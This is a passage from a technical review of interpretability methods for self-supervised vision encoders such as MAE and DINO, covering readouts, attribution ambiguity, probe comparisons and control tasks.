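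Fu and colleagues argue that MAE's decoder adds little. Attention from hidden patches to visible ones totalled 1.42 across the decoder's eight blocks, compared with 0.39 between hidden patches. They also trained CrossMAE, a version whose decoder can't pass information between hidden patches. Its reconstructions were almost as accurate as MAE's (a signal-to-noise ratio of 20.05 decibels against 20.11), so the encoder's output must already contain what is needed to make the patches fit together. This is strong evidence about CrossMAE but weaker evidence about MAE, whose encoder was trained with a different decoder.

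A simple decoder can still produce an uninformative picture. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders From a Local Contrastive Perspective* (2023) reports that a single convolution (a filter over neighbouring patches) or a weighted average has much the same effect as the transformer decoder. If the decoder mostly blends nearby patches, a convincing patch of fur may show only that the patches around it contained fur.

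Some of the decoder's picture may come from the original image. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* reports better representations when the decoder predicts normalised pixels, which lack each patch's overall brightness and contrast. Fu and colleagues restored that brightness and contrast from the true patches when they made pictures of the decoder's output.

They also split the reconstruction into a stack of images, one for each decoder block. If $f_0$ is the decoder's input for a hidden patch, $g_i$ is what block $i$ adds and $H$ is the last layer, then

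$$\mathrm{picture} = H(f_0) + H(g_1) + \dots + H(g_D)$$

This is direct logit attribution with pixels in place of logits, and it requires the same fixed divisor in the normalisation. Most of the detail appeared in the later decoder blocks. But the terms belong to the decoder, and the method can't be extended exactly to the encoder's attention heads because their contributions pass through the decoder's attention and MLP layers, which are nonlinear.

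*LoMAE* (2023) describes a masked autoencoder (MAE) that removes noise from CT scans. The paper adapts Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to make heat maps for classifiers. Standard Grad-CAM doesn't work for MAE because "there is no concept of 'logits' in MAE" and the last layer represents mainly low-level detail, so the adapted version uses a middle layer. The heat map shows which regions influence the reconstruction, but not what the encoder represents there.

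### DINO's prototypes as unnamed classes

DINO's projection head gives scores for a fixed list of prototypes, so it resembles a classifier more closely than MAE's decoder does. Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2024), in *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods*, treat each prototype as the centre of a cluster of images. If $y$ is the unit-length vector inside the head and all clusters are equally concentrated, the probability of cluster $k$ is

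$$P_k(y) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\,\mu_k\cdot y)}{\sum_j \exp(\kappa\,\mu_j\cdot y)}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the prototype and $\kappa$ is the concentration. A researcher can name a prototype afterwards by looking at the images that score highest on it. The name doesn't affect the scores, but it is still a guess. If the top images all show goldfinches, the prototype could stand for goldfinches, yellow birds or birds on thin branches.

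Applying the normalisation and the head to an intermediate class token gives a logit lens for prototypes. The tuned lens usually needs a loss computed from probabilities over a list of outcomes, and the head's 65,536 prototypes can serve as that list. Someone could then train the tuned lens's translators on unlabelled images without a probe.

The original DINO and RAD-DINO can be read through the outputs of their pretraining heads, but this isn't possible for DINOv2 or DINOv3 because Meta hasn't released their heads. The closest substitute is to cluster the final vectors. Alkin and colleagues' best clusters for DINOv2-giant matched ImageNet classes with 47.7% accuracy, compared with 18.5% for a large MAE. The clustering uses no labels, but unlike the head's outputs, the clusters played no part in training the encoder.

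Most of the prototypes are also duplicates. Govindarajan and colleagues counted prototypes as duplicates if they pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine distance below 0.025). Only 939 of the 65,536 were distinct in a base-size variant of DINO, and 1,157 in a small one. Training penalises uneven use of the prototypes, and duplicates let the network avoid this penalty without making its clusters equally large.

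Duplicate prototypes can distort the readout. Suppose a cluster of dog images has a probability of 0.7, split evenly over 70 copies of its prototype. Each copy then has a probability of 0.01, so an unrelated prototype with 0.05 and no copies would rank first. A researcher has to merge the copies before comparing prototypes.

Govindarajan and colleagues found that a penalty on similar prototypes largely solves the problem in iBOT, a relative of DINO. In a small model trained on photographs of 8,142 kinds of organism, the penalty raised the number of distinct prototypes from 1,804 to 7,895. DINOv2's penalty spreads out the image vectors instead, and in iBOT it left the number of distinct prototypes about as low as before. DINO may be harder to fix than iBOT, since *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) reports that another method of making prototypes more diverse destabilised DINO's training. A new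 training penalty also doesn't help anyone interpret an existing model.

The head also discards information that the encoder keeps. In four comparisons by Bordes and colleagues, linear classifiers were about 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate on the head's output than on the encoder's vector. A property missing from the prototype scores may therefore still be present in that vector. The head also contains a three-layer MLP, so a prototype isn't a direction in the encoder's space and its score can't be split exactly into contributions from attention heads.

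### Pictures from a separately trained generator

Some researchers use an image generator that was not part of the encoder's training. *Diffusion Lens* (2024) introduced this method for the text encoders of image generators. A diffusion model normally starts from random noise and turns it into an image in many small steps, guided by the text encoder's final vectors. The Diffusion Lens gives it vectors from layer $\ell$ instead, after the final normalisation:

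$$I_\ell = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Takatsuki and colleagues applied the method to the CLIP ViT-bigG/14 image encoder in the image generator Kandinsky 2.2. The encoder has 48 blocks with 16 attention heads each. Using eight ImageNet photographs, they found that pictures made from the residual stream began to resemble the input at around layer 30.

The method worked badly for single attention heads. Apart from a few in the last layers, many heads produced similar pictures that had little to do with the photograph. This is probably because a head adds nearly the same vector for every image, with only a small part that varies. Suppose it adds (5, 1) for a snake and (5, −1) for a cup. After normalisation, these vectors point in almost the same direction, so the generator produces almost the same picture.

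The Diffusion Steering Lens avoids this by comparing the head's output with its output on a meaningless image:

1. Run the encoder on the photograph and on an image of random noise, and record every component's output on both.
2. In the run on noise, replace the chosen head's output $c^*$ with $c^* + \alpha(c - c^*)$, where $c$ is its output on the photograph and $\alpha$ is 100.
3. Keep all later attention heads and MLPs at their recorded outputs on noise, so that none of them can react to the change.
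4. Give the final vector to the generator.

Since nothing later reacts, the final residual stream is the one for noise, $z^*$, plus the exaggerated difference:

$$z_{\mathrm{new}} = z^* + \alpha\,(c - c^*)$$

If the head in the example adds (5, 0) for noise, the subtraction leaves (0, 1) for the snake and (0, −1) for the cup, which are opposite directions. With a large $\alpha$, this difference dominates the final vector, and normalisation removes the excess length. Takatsuki and colleagues found that low values of $\alpha$ gave noisy pictures and values above 10 gave stable ones.

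They tested the pictures by removing heads. Heads whose pictures resembled the photograph tended to matter more to the encoder's final vector, and this relationship was weaker for pictures from the plain Diffusion Lens. In a second test, they pasted a flower onto photographs and asked a vision-language model which heads' pictures mainly showed a flower. Removing those heads moved the final vector further back towards the original photograph's vector than removing randomly chosen heads did. Choosing heads this way worked nearly as well as choosing them by measuring the effect of removing each one. The pictures therefore help predict what a head contributes, at least for a large added object.

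Pictures can also show concepts that lists of words miss. In tests by Braun and colleagues, pictures made from one word's vector showed the unnamed object in at least two thirds of questions in all five models. The logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens put the object among their top ten words in at most four questions per model. However, these were vectors for text, and the generator was part of the model.

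Takatsuki and colleagues used an encoder that already had a matching generator. They warn that the generator can introduce artefacts and that steering may change what the vector represents. They leave encoders without a pretrained generator, such as DINO and MAE, to future work. Applying the method to these encoders requires training a generator first.

### How much a generator invents

Bordes and colleagues had already trained such a generator for DINO, though for a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) instead of a vision transformer. Their diffusion model learned, without labels, to produce ImageNet photographs from the encoder's 2,048-number vectors. It can make many different pictures from one vector. The researchers interpret whatever stays the same across these pictures as information in the vector, and whatever varies as added by the generator.

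By this test, self-supervised vectors kept information about object size, background colours and whether a photograph was in colour. This was surprising because training rewarded the networks for producing similar outputs when such properties changed. Pictures made from the projection head's output varied much more, so most of the insensitivity to these changes seems to arise in the head.

Like a regression translator, the generator can exploit correlations. If a vector represents a duck but not the water around it, the generator may still draw water every time, and the test would wrongly indicate that the vector represents the water.

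Bordes and colleagues also ran the generated pictures back through DINO. Each picture's nearest neighbour among 50,000 validation images was almost always the original photograph (mean rank 1.00). This test rules out pictures that the encoder would treat as very different from the original, but it can't detect water that the generator invented if the encoder ignores water. A photograph of a duck on a road would be a better test for that. The generator reproduced some characteristics of images from outside ImageNet, so it probably doesn't only repeat familiar scenes.

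The method accepts any kind of vector, so it could be used with MAE. But each encoder needs its own generator, so differences between the pictures generated for two encoders could come from the generators.

### The final vector as the target

An even simpler approach replaces the missing class weights with the final vector itself. If $z=\sum_i c_i$, the score of component $i$ is how far it moves the vector in the direction of the final result:

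$$s_i = \frac{c_i\cdot z}{\lVert z\rVert}, \qquad \sum_i s_i = \lVert z\rVert$$

In the two-component encoder used earlier, where $c_1=(2,0)$ and $c_2=(0,1)$, the scores are about 1.79 and 0.45, which add up to the final vector's length, 2.24. Their ratio is four to one, compared with two to one under the class weights (1,1). Scoring with the final vector gives extra weight to components that are already large, while class weights can single out a small contribution that matters for a decision.

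A component can also score high even if its output is the same for every image. Suppose one component always adds (10,0) and another adds (0,1) for birds and (0,−1) for fish. For a bird, the first scores 9.95 and the second about 0.10, although only the second distinguishes the two animals. If bird and fish images are equally common, subtracting each component's average output before scoring changes the scores to 0 and 1. Even then, the score measures only how much a component contributes, and showing that it separates birds from fish requires another method.

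*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) traces how DINO represents a class, which requires a named target. One of the targets it uses is the average DINO vector of the images in that class. That average stays within the encoder's own space, but someone has to supply the class labels.

A researcher can describe a vector without labels by storing the vectors of many images, finding its nearest neighbours among them, and looking at the corresponding pictures. Comparing vectors from the same layer also avoids the problem of coordinates that change between layers. But the pictures may have several things in common, and the method doesn't reveal which of them made the vectors close. MAE's neighbours are also less informative about objects than DINO's, as the two models' nearest-neighbour accuracies on ImageNet showed.

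### A sensitivity metric that needs no labels

The final vector can also show which directions in an earlier layer matter. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, calculated how the final class token of DINOv2-S responds to small changes in a patch token after the first of its 12 blocks. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives, a small change $\delta$ moves the final vector by about $J\delta$. The average squared distance is

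$$\mathbb{E}\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 = \delta^\top M\,\delta, \qquad M=\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]$$

The Jacobian lens averages $J$ itself, so positive and negative effects can cancel. This is why it misses both numbers in the earlier example where a block computes the product $st$. The squared derivatives in that example are always 1, so $M$ gives both numbers full weight. $M$ also gives zero weight to a number that later blocks delete.

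Saini and colleagues estimated $M$ from 100 unlabelled images in 35 seconds on one graphics processor. The 64 most influential of the 384 independent directions in $M$ accounted for 76.5% of the total sensitivity. The researchers used only those 64 to measure how different two images look. On TID2013, a collection of distorted photographs with human quality ratings, the rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.784 to 0.850.

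The gain depends on which directions are kept, not just on keeping fewer. Averaged over four collections, 64 random directions scored 0.772, the same as all 384. The 64 directions of greatest variation scored 0.851, and the 64 chosen by the encoder's sensitivity scored 0.905. Saini and colleagues repeated the procedure on 14 encoders, and it improved on the unweighted features in every one. They calculated $M$ without human ratings but used ratings to choose among 245 versions of the method.

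In one comparison, JPEG compression and colour noise produced nearly the same pixel error in a photograph, but people judged the compression to be much worse. The 64 directions captured 14.3% of the change that compression made to the patch vectors and only 6.4% of the change from noise, so DINOv2's output is less sensitive to the kind of change that colour noise causes. This work measures similarity between images, and its method ranks the 64 directions by influence but doesn't identify what any of them represents.

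### No common scale or vocabulary

These methods describe one encoder at a time. Their results are in different units, and most of those units have no meaning outside the model:

| Readout | What it measures | Obstacle to comparing two encoders |
|---|---|---|
| MAE's decoder | Pixels, or the error in predicting them | DINO has no such decoder |
| DINO's prototypes | Probabilities of unnamed clusters | Each training run produces its own clusters |
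| Generated pictures | Whatever a viewer recognises | Each encoder needs its own generator |
| Score against the final vector | Length in the encoder's space | Lengths depend on the encoder's scale |
| Nearest neighbours | Order of images in a collection | The order can be compared, but has no names |
| $\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]$ | Squared movement of the final vector | The directions belong to one encoder |

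Dividing the scores by the final vector's length turns the toy encoder's 1.79 and 0.45 into shares of 80% and 20%, which could be compared with another encoder's shares. This rescaling solves only part of the problem, because a component with an 80% share might represent the object in one encoder and the background in another.

Nearest neighbours come closest to a common vocabulary, because two encoders can search the same collection of photographs. Researchers can then measure how often the encoders retrieve the same neighbours without naming anything. Some studies went further and compared how well the encoders performed. Alkin and colleagues used ImageNet labels to decide which encoder represents objects better, and Saini and colleagues used human ratings to decide which one captures image quality better. Both comparisons depended on outside information, which this approach was meant to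 avoid.

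## Do comparisons between models survive a change of readout?

Researchers who compare DINO with MAE usually apply the same external standard to both, such as ImageNet's labels. They fit a classifier to each encoder and compare the accuracies, the layers where the class becomes readable, or the components that contribute to the prediction. Each result describes an encoder together with its classifier. A different classifier can change how the models rank, and two classifiers that agree on every image can still give different explanations.

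### Equal accuracy leaves the explanation open

The two-component encoder adds (2,0) and then (0,1). Suppose that a different image only scales both contributions by the same factor, so that every final vector is a multiple of (2,1). Three readouts then give the same logit:

| Class weights | Logit | Credit to the first component | Credit to the second | Length of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
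| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (0.5, 2) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.06 |
| (1.2, 0.6) | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.34 |

The logits match for every image, so accuracy tests can't distinguish the three readouts. A researcher who fitted the first readout to one copy of the encoder and the second to another copy would conclude that two identical networks work differently. Ablation results also depend on the readout. Removing the first component lowers the logit from 3 to 1, 2 or 0.6. The encoder looks robust under the second readout, which keeps two thirds of the logit, and fragile under the third, which loses 80% of it.

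In general, if a vector $u$ has a dot product of zero with every final vector, adding it to the class weights leaves all the logits alone and moves credit between components:

$$(w+u)\cdot z = w\cdot z, \qquad (w+u)\cdot c_i = w\cdot c_i + u\cdot c_i, \qquad \sum_i u\cdot c_i = 0$$

A weak penalty on large weights favours the third readout, the shortest vector that gives these logits. This makes the answer unique, but the preference for short weights comes from the training procedure, not the encoder. The shortest vector points along (2,1), so the components' attributions are in a ratio of four to one, the same as when they are scored against the final vector. Without a penalty, plain gradient descent only adds multiples of the training vectors to the weights, so it never changes any part of the starting weights that is at right angles to all of those vectors. Two researchers who start from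 different random weights can therefore get equal logits but different attributions.

Real encoders match this case exactly if there are fewer training images than entries in the vector. With 500 images and 768 entries, at least 268 independent directions have no effect on any training logit. ImageNet has over a million training images, which normally rules out exact ties but not near ones. The risky directions are those where the components vary but their sum hardly does, for example because a late attention head cancels a day-or-night signal from an earlier one. Suppose the final vectors vary by about 0.01 along such a direction, while two components vary by about 1 and nearly cancel. Adding five times that direction to the class weights shifts the logit by about 0.05 and each component's attribution by about 5.

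Softmax classifiers have a further ambiguity that more images can't remove. Adding the same vector $v$ to every class's weights shifts all the logits by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same, but each component's attribution changes by $v\cdot c_i$. The difference between two classes, such as $(w_{\mathrm{cat}}-w_{\mathrm{dog}})\cdot c_i$, doesn't change. It is therefore safer to compare models using attributions to the difference between cat and dog than attributions to cat alone.

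A similar problem appears in trained probes. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, fitted a probe that scores every patch, ranks the patches by score, and sums them with a fixed weight for each rank. The first version takes these weights from a recurrent filter, which limits the patterns they can form, and the second learns each weight separately. For DINOv2 on photographs of bird species, the two versions were about equally accurate, at 81.9% and 80.6%. But the 20 highest-ranked patches were on average 0.53 times as far apart as random patches in the first version and 0.83 times in the second. DINOv2's evidence therefore seems concentrated in a small region under the first probe but fairly scattered under the second.

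Refitting a single design can give much more stable results. When Wang and Zhang trained the filter version five times on MAE and ImageNet, the runs ranked the patches almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.994) and shared 94.3% of their top 20. But on the much smaller bird dataset, the version with separately learned weights averaged 46.5% accuracy for MAE, with a standard deviation of 18 points between runs. Refitting the probe can reveal this instability, but not the effect of the design itself.

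### Class token or patches

The choice of token alone can reverse a ranking. In the same study, Wang and Zhang trained linear classifiers on four frozen base-size encoders, using either the class token or the average of the patch tokens. One of the four was BEiT, which, like MAE, learns by predicting hidden patches, though it predicts entries in a codebook instead of pixels. The figures are accuracies on photographs of bird species and car models:

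| Frozen encoder | Birds, class token | Birds, average patch | Cars, class token | Cars, average patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 89.5% | 68.6% | 87.5% | 75.1% |
| Supervised ViT | 85.5% | 85.1% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| BEiT | 80.8% | 88.3% | 57.3% | 76.4% |
| MAE | 28.9% | 19.4% | 16.6% | 17.6% |

On birds, DINOv2 leads BEiT by about 9 points with the class token and trails it by about 20 with the average patch. Each ranking is correct for its readout, but they don't support a general claim about which encoder represents birds better. The comparison also provides little evidence about masked training itself, because the BEiT checkpoint's name ends in "ft22k", which suggests that its developers had fine-tuned it on labels.

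This is partly because DINO's loss trains the class token directly and MAE's doesn't. *Beyond [cls]* (Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues, 2024) examined the consequences by measuring attention, the only way a class token can collect information from patches. The paper compared a base-size MAE with DINO and two other encoders trained to produce similar outputs for different views of an image.

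MAE's class token attended to itself much more than the class tokens of the other encoders did. It spread the rest of its attention almost evenly over the patches, with an entropy close to 5.27, the maximum for 196 patches. In the other encoders, the entropy fell in the deeper blocks, so their class tokens drew on fewer patches. When Przewięźlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned MAE to classify images, the entropy fell to a similar level, but the class token attended to itself even more. The even spread is therefore a better explanation for MAE's weak class token than the token's attention to itself.

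Averaging the patches doesn't solve the problem, because it gives background patches as much weight as object patches. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues instead train a small linear function that gives each patch a weight, and classify the weighted sum. They report that this improves results for a wide range of masked models without changing the encoders. In Wang and Zhang's experiments, replacing the plain average with a similar head raised MAE's ImageNet accuracy from 58.1% to 67.7%.

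The weighted sum still allows attribution if the researcher records the weights for each image and holds them constant:

$$w\cdot\sum_i s_i z_i = \sum_i s_i\,(w\cdot z_i)$$

But the readout now determines how much each patch counts. When this heat map is compared with one from DINO's class token, a trained readout has weighted the patches for MAE, while the encoder's own attention has weighted them for DINO. If MAE's map is more sharply focused, the difference could come from the readout.

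### The last block does different work in different encoders

In larger MAE models, the best representation for recognising objects comes before the final block. Alkin and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour accuracy rises steeply in the middle blocks, then declines towards the end of the encoder, where the reconstruction loss starts improving faster again. But most comparisons use the final block of each encoder, on the assumption that it holds the finished representation.

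Alkin and colleagues attribute the decline in the last encoder blocks to MAE's small decoder. The encoder has 76.7% of the parameters in the base model and 96.0% in the huge one. They argue that a decoder this small reaches its limit, so the last encoder blocks take over part of the reconstruction. The decline also appears in larger versions of several other masked models. In MAE, it also appears when a linear probe labels image regions, so it isn't specific to nearest neighbours. The explanation is less certain than the pattern, because CrossMAE works well with a deeper decoder and yet, as Alkin and colleagues acknowledge, its later encoder blocks also get worse.

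A last-layer readout therefore puts MAE at a disadvantage, and reusing that readout as a logit lens increases it. The lens measures how closely each earlier layer resembles the last one, which has partly shifted to reconstruction. Class information might seem to appear late in MAE, or only weakly, even though a probe trained separately on each layer would detect it in the middle layers.

Including a few more blocks doesn't remove the disadvantage. When Alkin and colleagues joined the class tokens of the last four blocks, nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 58.1% to 61.4% for the huge MAE and from 83.0% to 83.9% for DINOv2-giant. The gap shrank by only 2.4 points, perhaps because MAE's last four blocks all come after its peak. Fitting a separate probe to every block and comparing each encoder's best block is fairer, provided that the researcher chooses the block on one set of images and measures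 accuracy on another. Otherwise, an encoder with more blocks has more chances to score well by luck.

### How much the readout can do

A more flexible readout usually helps some encoders more than others. Alkin and colleagues give ImageNet results for two large ViTs that learned from the same images, MAE and iBOT:

| Method | MAE | iBOT | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, last block | 60.6% | 78.0% | iBOT by 17.4 points |
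| Nearest neighbours, last four blocks | 63.3% | 78.9% | iBOT by 15.6 |
| Linear probe | 77.5% | 81.1% | iBOT by 3.6 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 85.7% | 84.8% | MAE by 0.9 |

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the last row shows how good a starting point the weights are. It doesn't establish whether MAE's frozen vectors contain at least as much information about classes as iBOT's, in a form that a linear probe can't use. Testing that requires stronger probes on a frozen encoder.

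Wang and Zhang compared five readouts of a base-size MAE on ImageNet. Accuracy was 56.7% for the class token, 58.1% for the average patch, 67.7% with attention pooling and 68.5% with a DeepSets head, which transforms the patches before pooling them. A small transformer with 3 million weights reached 71.6%. The two simplest readouts therefore miss much of the class information in MAE's patches. Wang and Zhang trained all the heads for only five epochs, so part of the difference could reflect how quickly each one learns.

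On birds, DINOv2 leads MAE by 61 points when both use a linear classifier on the class token. With the same small transformer, the lead falls to 17 points. The transformer receives only patch tokens, so switching to it changes the readout's input as well as its capacity. Compared with using the average patch token, the transformer adds 51 points for MAE, 19 for DINOv2 and nothing for the supervised ViT. On cars, MAE trails the supervised ViT by 40 points with the class token but leads it by 2.4 with the transformer.

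The right readout capacity depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to use the features with a linear classifier should compare linear probes. Someone testing whether the information is present at all needs flexible probes, and has to rule out that the readout computed the answer itself. For attribution, the drawbacks of a flexible head outweigh its benefits, because its logits no longer split exactly into the encoder's contributions.

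### A layer ablation with uncertain heads

Balasubramanian and colleagues compared how six encoders depend on their layers. They replaced each layer's contribution with its average over the dataset, one layer after another from the last to the first, and measured ImageNet accuracy as more layers were replaced. The accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 fell to zero after they lost their last few layers. The accuracy of DINO and three supervised models, DeiT, Swin and MaxViT, declined gradually and reached zero only after they lost more than half their layers. Losing the last four layers had almost no effect on MaxViT, the deepest of the six.

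The first two models weren't trained on ImageNet, but the other four were. Balasubramanian and colleagues infer that training on ImageNet makes an encoder store features useful for that task redundantly across many layers.

The experiment needs class scores from all six models, but only DeiT, Swin and MaxViT have a native class layer, which presumably produced their scores. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't name the readout for the other three. The published classifiers for DINO and DINOv2 differ in the tokens and layers they use, and CLIP can use either its text encoder or a linear probe. In the two-component encoder, losing one component removed either a third of the logit or 80% of it, depending only on the class weights. A slow decline could therefore reflect a readout that draws on many layers, even if the encoders are equally redundant.

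Two observations suggest that the readout doesn't fully explain the differences between models. DINO declined slowly, like the supervised models, even though it has no native class layer, so a slow decline doesn't require one. In their block-replacement experiments, Cannistraci and colleagues trained a new classifier for every shortened network and found that the last block mattered much more in DINOv2 than in DeiT, so that difference probably survives a change of readout.

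The proposed cause is much less certain. The best pair for isolating the effect of ImageNet is DINO and DINOv2, but DINOv2 also has smaller patches, a far larger training set and a second loss for hidden patches. Its training set is also related to ImageNet, since Oquab and colleagues built it partly by searching for web images that resemble ImageNet's. A better test would be to train one method on two different image collections and score both encoders with the same kind of classifier.

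### One probe for every model

A better-controlled comparison asks whether an encoder represents which patches belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes on pairs of patch vectors $x$ and $y$ from ADE20K, a collection of scenes with outlined objects. Their main probe estimates the probability that both patches lie on one object:

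$$p(\text{same}) = \sigma\big(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\big)$$

Here σ maps the score to the range from 0 to 1. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ project the patches onto a small number of directions and differ only in the signs of their rows, so swapping the patches doesn't change the score.

The product-based probe multiplies features of one patch by features of the other, which a linear probe can't do. If a feature is 1 on one dog and −1 on another, two patches of the same dog give the pairs (1,1) and (−1,−1), and patches of different dogs give (1,−1) and (−1,1). The product is 1 for the same dog and −1 for different dogs. A linear probe that treats both patches alike can use only the sum, which is 2 or −2 for the same dog and 0 for different dogs, so no single threshold separates them. In DINOv2-Large, the product-based probe did better than the linear one from the middle layers onwards.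 Using the same probe for every model therefore isn't enough to make a comparison informative, because all the models will look equally poor if the probe can't express the property.

Li and colleagues resized the images so that every model divided them into the same patches. Most pairs lie on different objects, so always answering "different" is correct 72.6% of the time. The fourth column divides each model's gain by the 27.4 points between that baseline and a perfect score:

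| Encoder | Best accuracy | Gain over baseline | Share of possible gain | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 points | 51% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 14.9 | 54% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 | 59% | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 11.6 | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 10.3 | 38% | 0.65 |
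| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 3.7 | 14% | 0.13 |

This design avoids most of the problems in the ablation study. Every model gets an added readout, including the two with native ones. The probe takes patches, so MAE's weak class token doesn't matter. Each model is compared at its own best layer, which matters because the supervised ViT peaks less than halfway through its layers and MAE about an eighth of the way through. A constant answer scores 72.6%, so MAE's 76.3% is only 3.7 points above the baseline, while DINOv2-Large's 90.2% is 17.6 points above it.

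MAE's deficit is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between the supervised ViT and CLIP is not. They differ by 1.3 points, about as much as DINOv2-Large and DINOv2-Giant, which share a training method. MAE's small gain also doesn't prove that it fails to group patches into objects. MAE benefited most from flexible heads in Wang and Zhang's experiments, and Przewięźlikowski and colleagues cite earlier evidence that its patches form meaningful clusters. A different pairwise probe might recover more.

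Li and colleagues conclude that particular training objectives produce this grouping. The result is consistent with that, but the models were also trained on different images, and DINOv2 was trained on far more than any other self-supervised model in the comparison. The baseline is also easy to beat, because neighbouring patches often belong to the same object and a probe may use position or colour. A stricter baseline would apply the same probe to an encoder with randomly reset blocks.

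### Fairer comparisons

The most useful precaution is to fit the same added readout to every model, including those that have a native head. Researchers can then compare the added and native readouts on a supervised ViT to see how much the choice matters. In the CompAlign experiment on DeiT, the labels that the two readouts gave a component shared fewer than two names in ten on average. If someone labelled DeiT with its native head and DINO through CLIP, most of the names would probably differ even if the two encoders worked in the same way.

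Comparing models with the same readout design also requires training the readouts in the same way. *Efficient Probing heads* nearly does this, but it mixes best-epoch and last-epoch heads. Combining figures from separate papers is riskier. Oquab and colleagues report a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 49.4% for the huge MAE on ImageNet, while Alkin and colleagues report 58.1%.

Any single readout suits some encoders better than others, so a comparison should report several and keep only the conclusions that hold across them. In Wang and Zhang's results, MAE comes last on birds with all 14 readouts they tested, but its last place on cars and DINOv2's lead over BEiT on birds depend on the readout.

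For a comparison of DINO and MAE that includes attributions, a reasonable protocol would be:

1. Fit the same linear classifier to every block of both encoders, once on the class token and once on the average patch.
2. Choose the best block for each encoder on one set of images and report its accuracy on another.
3. Repeat with one attentive design, and train it until accuracy levels off for both encoders.
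4. Refit each linear classifier from several random starts and on different subsets of the images. Compare the components' contributions to the difference between two classes, and discard any whose ranking changes between fits.
5. Run the same steps on a supervised ViT and check the results against its native head.

The fourth step matters most for interpretability, because the accuracies can be stable while the attributions are not.

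Some comparisons need no readout. The attention measurements in *Beyond [cls]* use shares and entropies, which have the same meaning in every ViT, and the fine-tuned MAE served as a control with the same architecture. These measurements describe where information could flow, but not what it is about. They also depend on which token is measured. MAE's class token attends more evenly than DINO's, but Przewięźlikowski and colleagues found that MAE's patch tokens attend more selectively, so the statement that "MAE spreads its attention widely" is true only of its class token.

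Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity measure that Maniparambil and colleagues applied to images and captions, also works between two vision encoders. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two encoders' vectors for the same images, one image per row and with the averages subtracted, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

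where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating or rescaling either encoder's space doesn't change the result, so there are no class weights to choose. However, large features dominate it. Suppose one encoder's vector is $(10s, t)$ and another's is $(10s, v)$, where $s$ distinguishes birds from fish, $t$ day from night, and $v$ images with writing from those without. If all three are independent and equal to 1 or −1 equally often, the CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. Yet a linear probe for day and night would be right every time on the first encoder and half the time on the second.

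## Does an added readout show what the encoder itself computes?

Suppose a linear probe on a middle layer of DINO identifies goldfinches correctly nine times out of ten. This doesn't establish that DINO has recognised the bird by that layer and uses this to build its final vector. The probe may have learned to recognise goldfinches itself, from something as crude as the amount of yellow in the image. Or DINO may represent goldfinches at that layer without the later layers using that information.

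Researchers change the probe's labels or the encoder beneath it to test whether the result comes from the probe itself. They have to change the encoder's vectors and observe the output to test whether later layers use the information. The effect is hard to interpret when the encoder's output has no named categories.

### Control tasks: the same probe with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had from its vector in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammatical information in the vectors doesn't help here, so a probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag.

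$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the MLP could have reached much of its score by memorising words. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, low selectivity means that researchers can't tell whether a probe relied on the property or on something spurious. It doesn't prove that the property is absent.

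Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer's selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would raise a probe's accuracy without revealing much about grammar. Probe accuracy could mislead researchers in the same way when they use it to choose an encoder's best block.

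Control tasks need some adjustment for images. Photographs don't recur the way words do, so no probe could predict a random label for a new photograph. A vision version could instead divide ImageNet's 1,000 categories into ten random groups and train the probe to predict which group an image belongs to. A group might contain goldfinches, teapots and fire engines, so the probe would have to memorise which categories are in it.

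However, success on such a task depends partly on the encoder. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't encode the answers to a random task. In the ImageNet version, an encoder that separates all 1,000 categories cleanly would make random groups easy to learn, so the probe would look unselective because the encoder was good.

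### Random-block controls: the same labels with an untrained encoder

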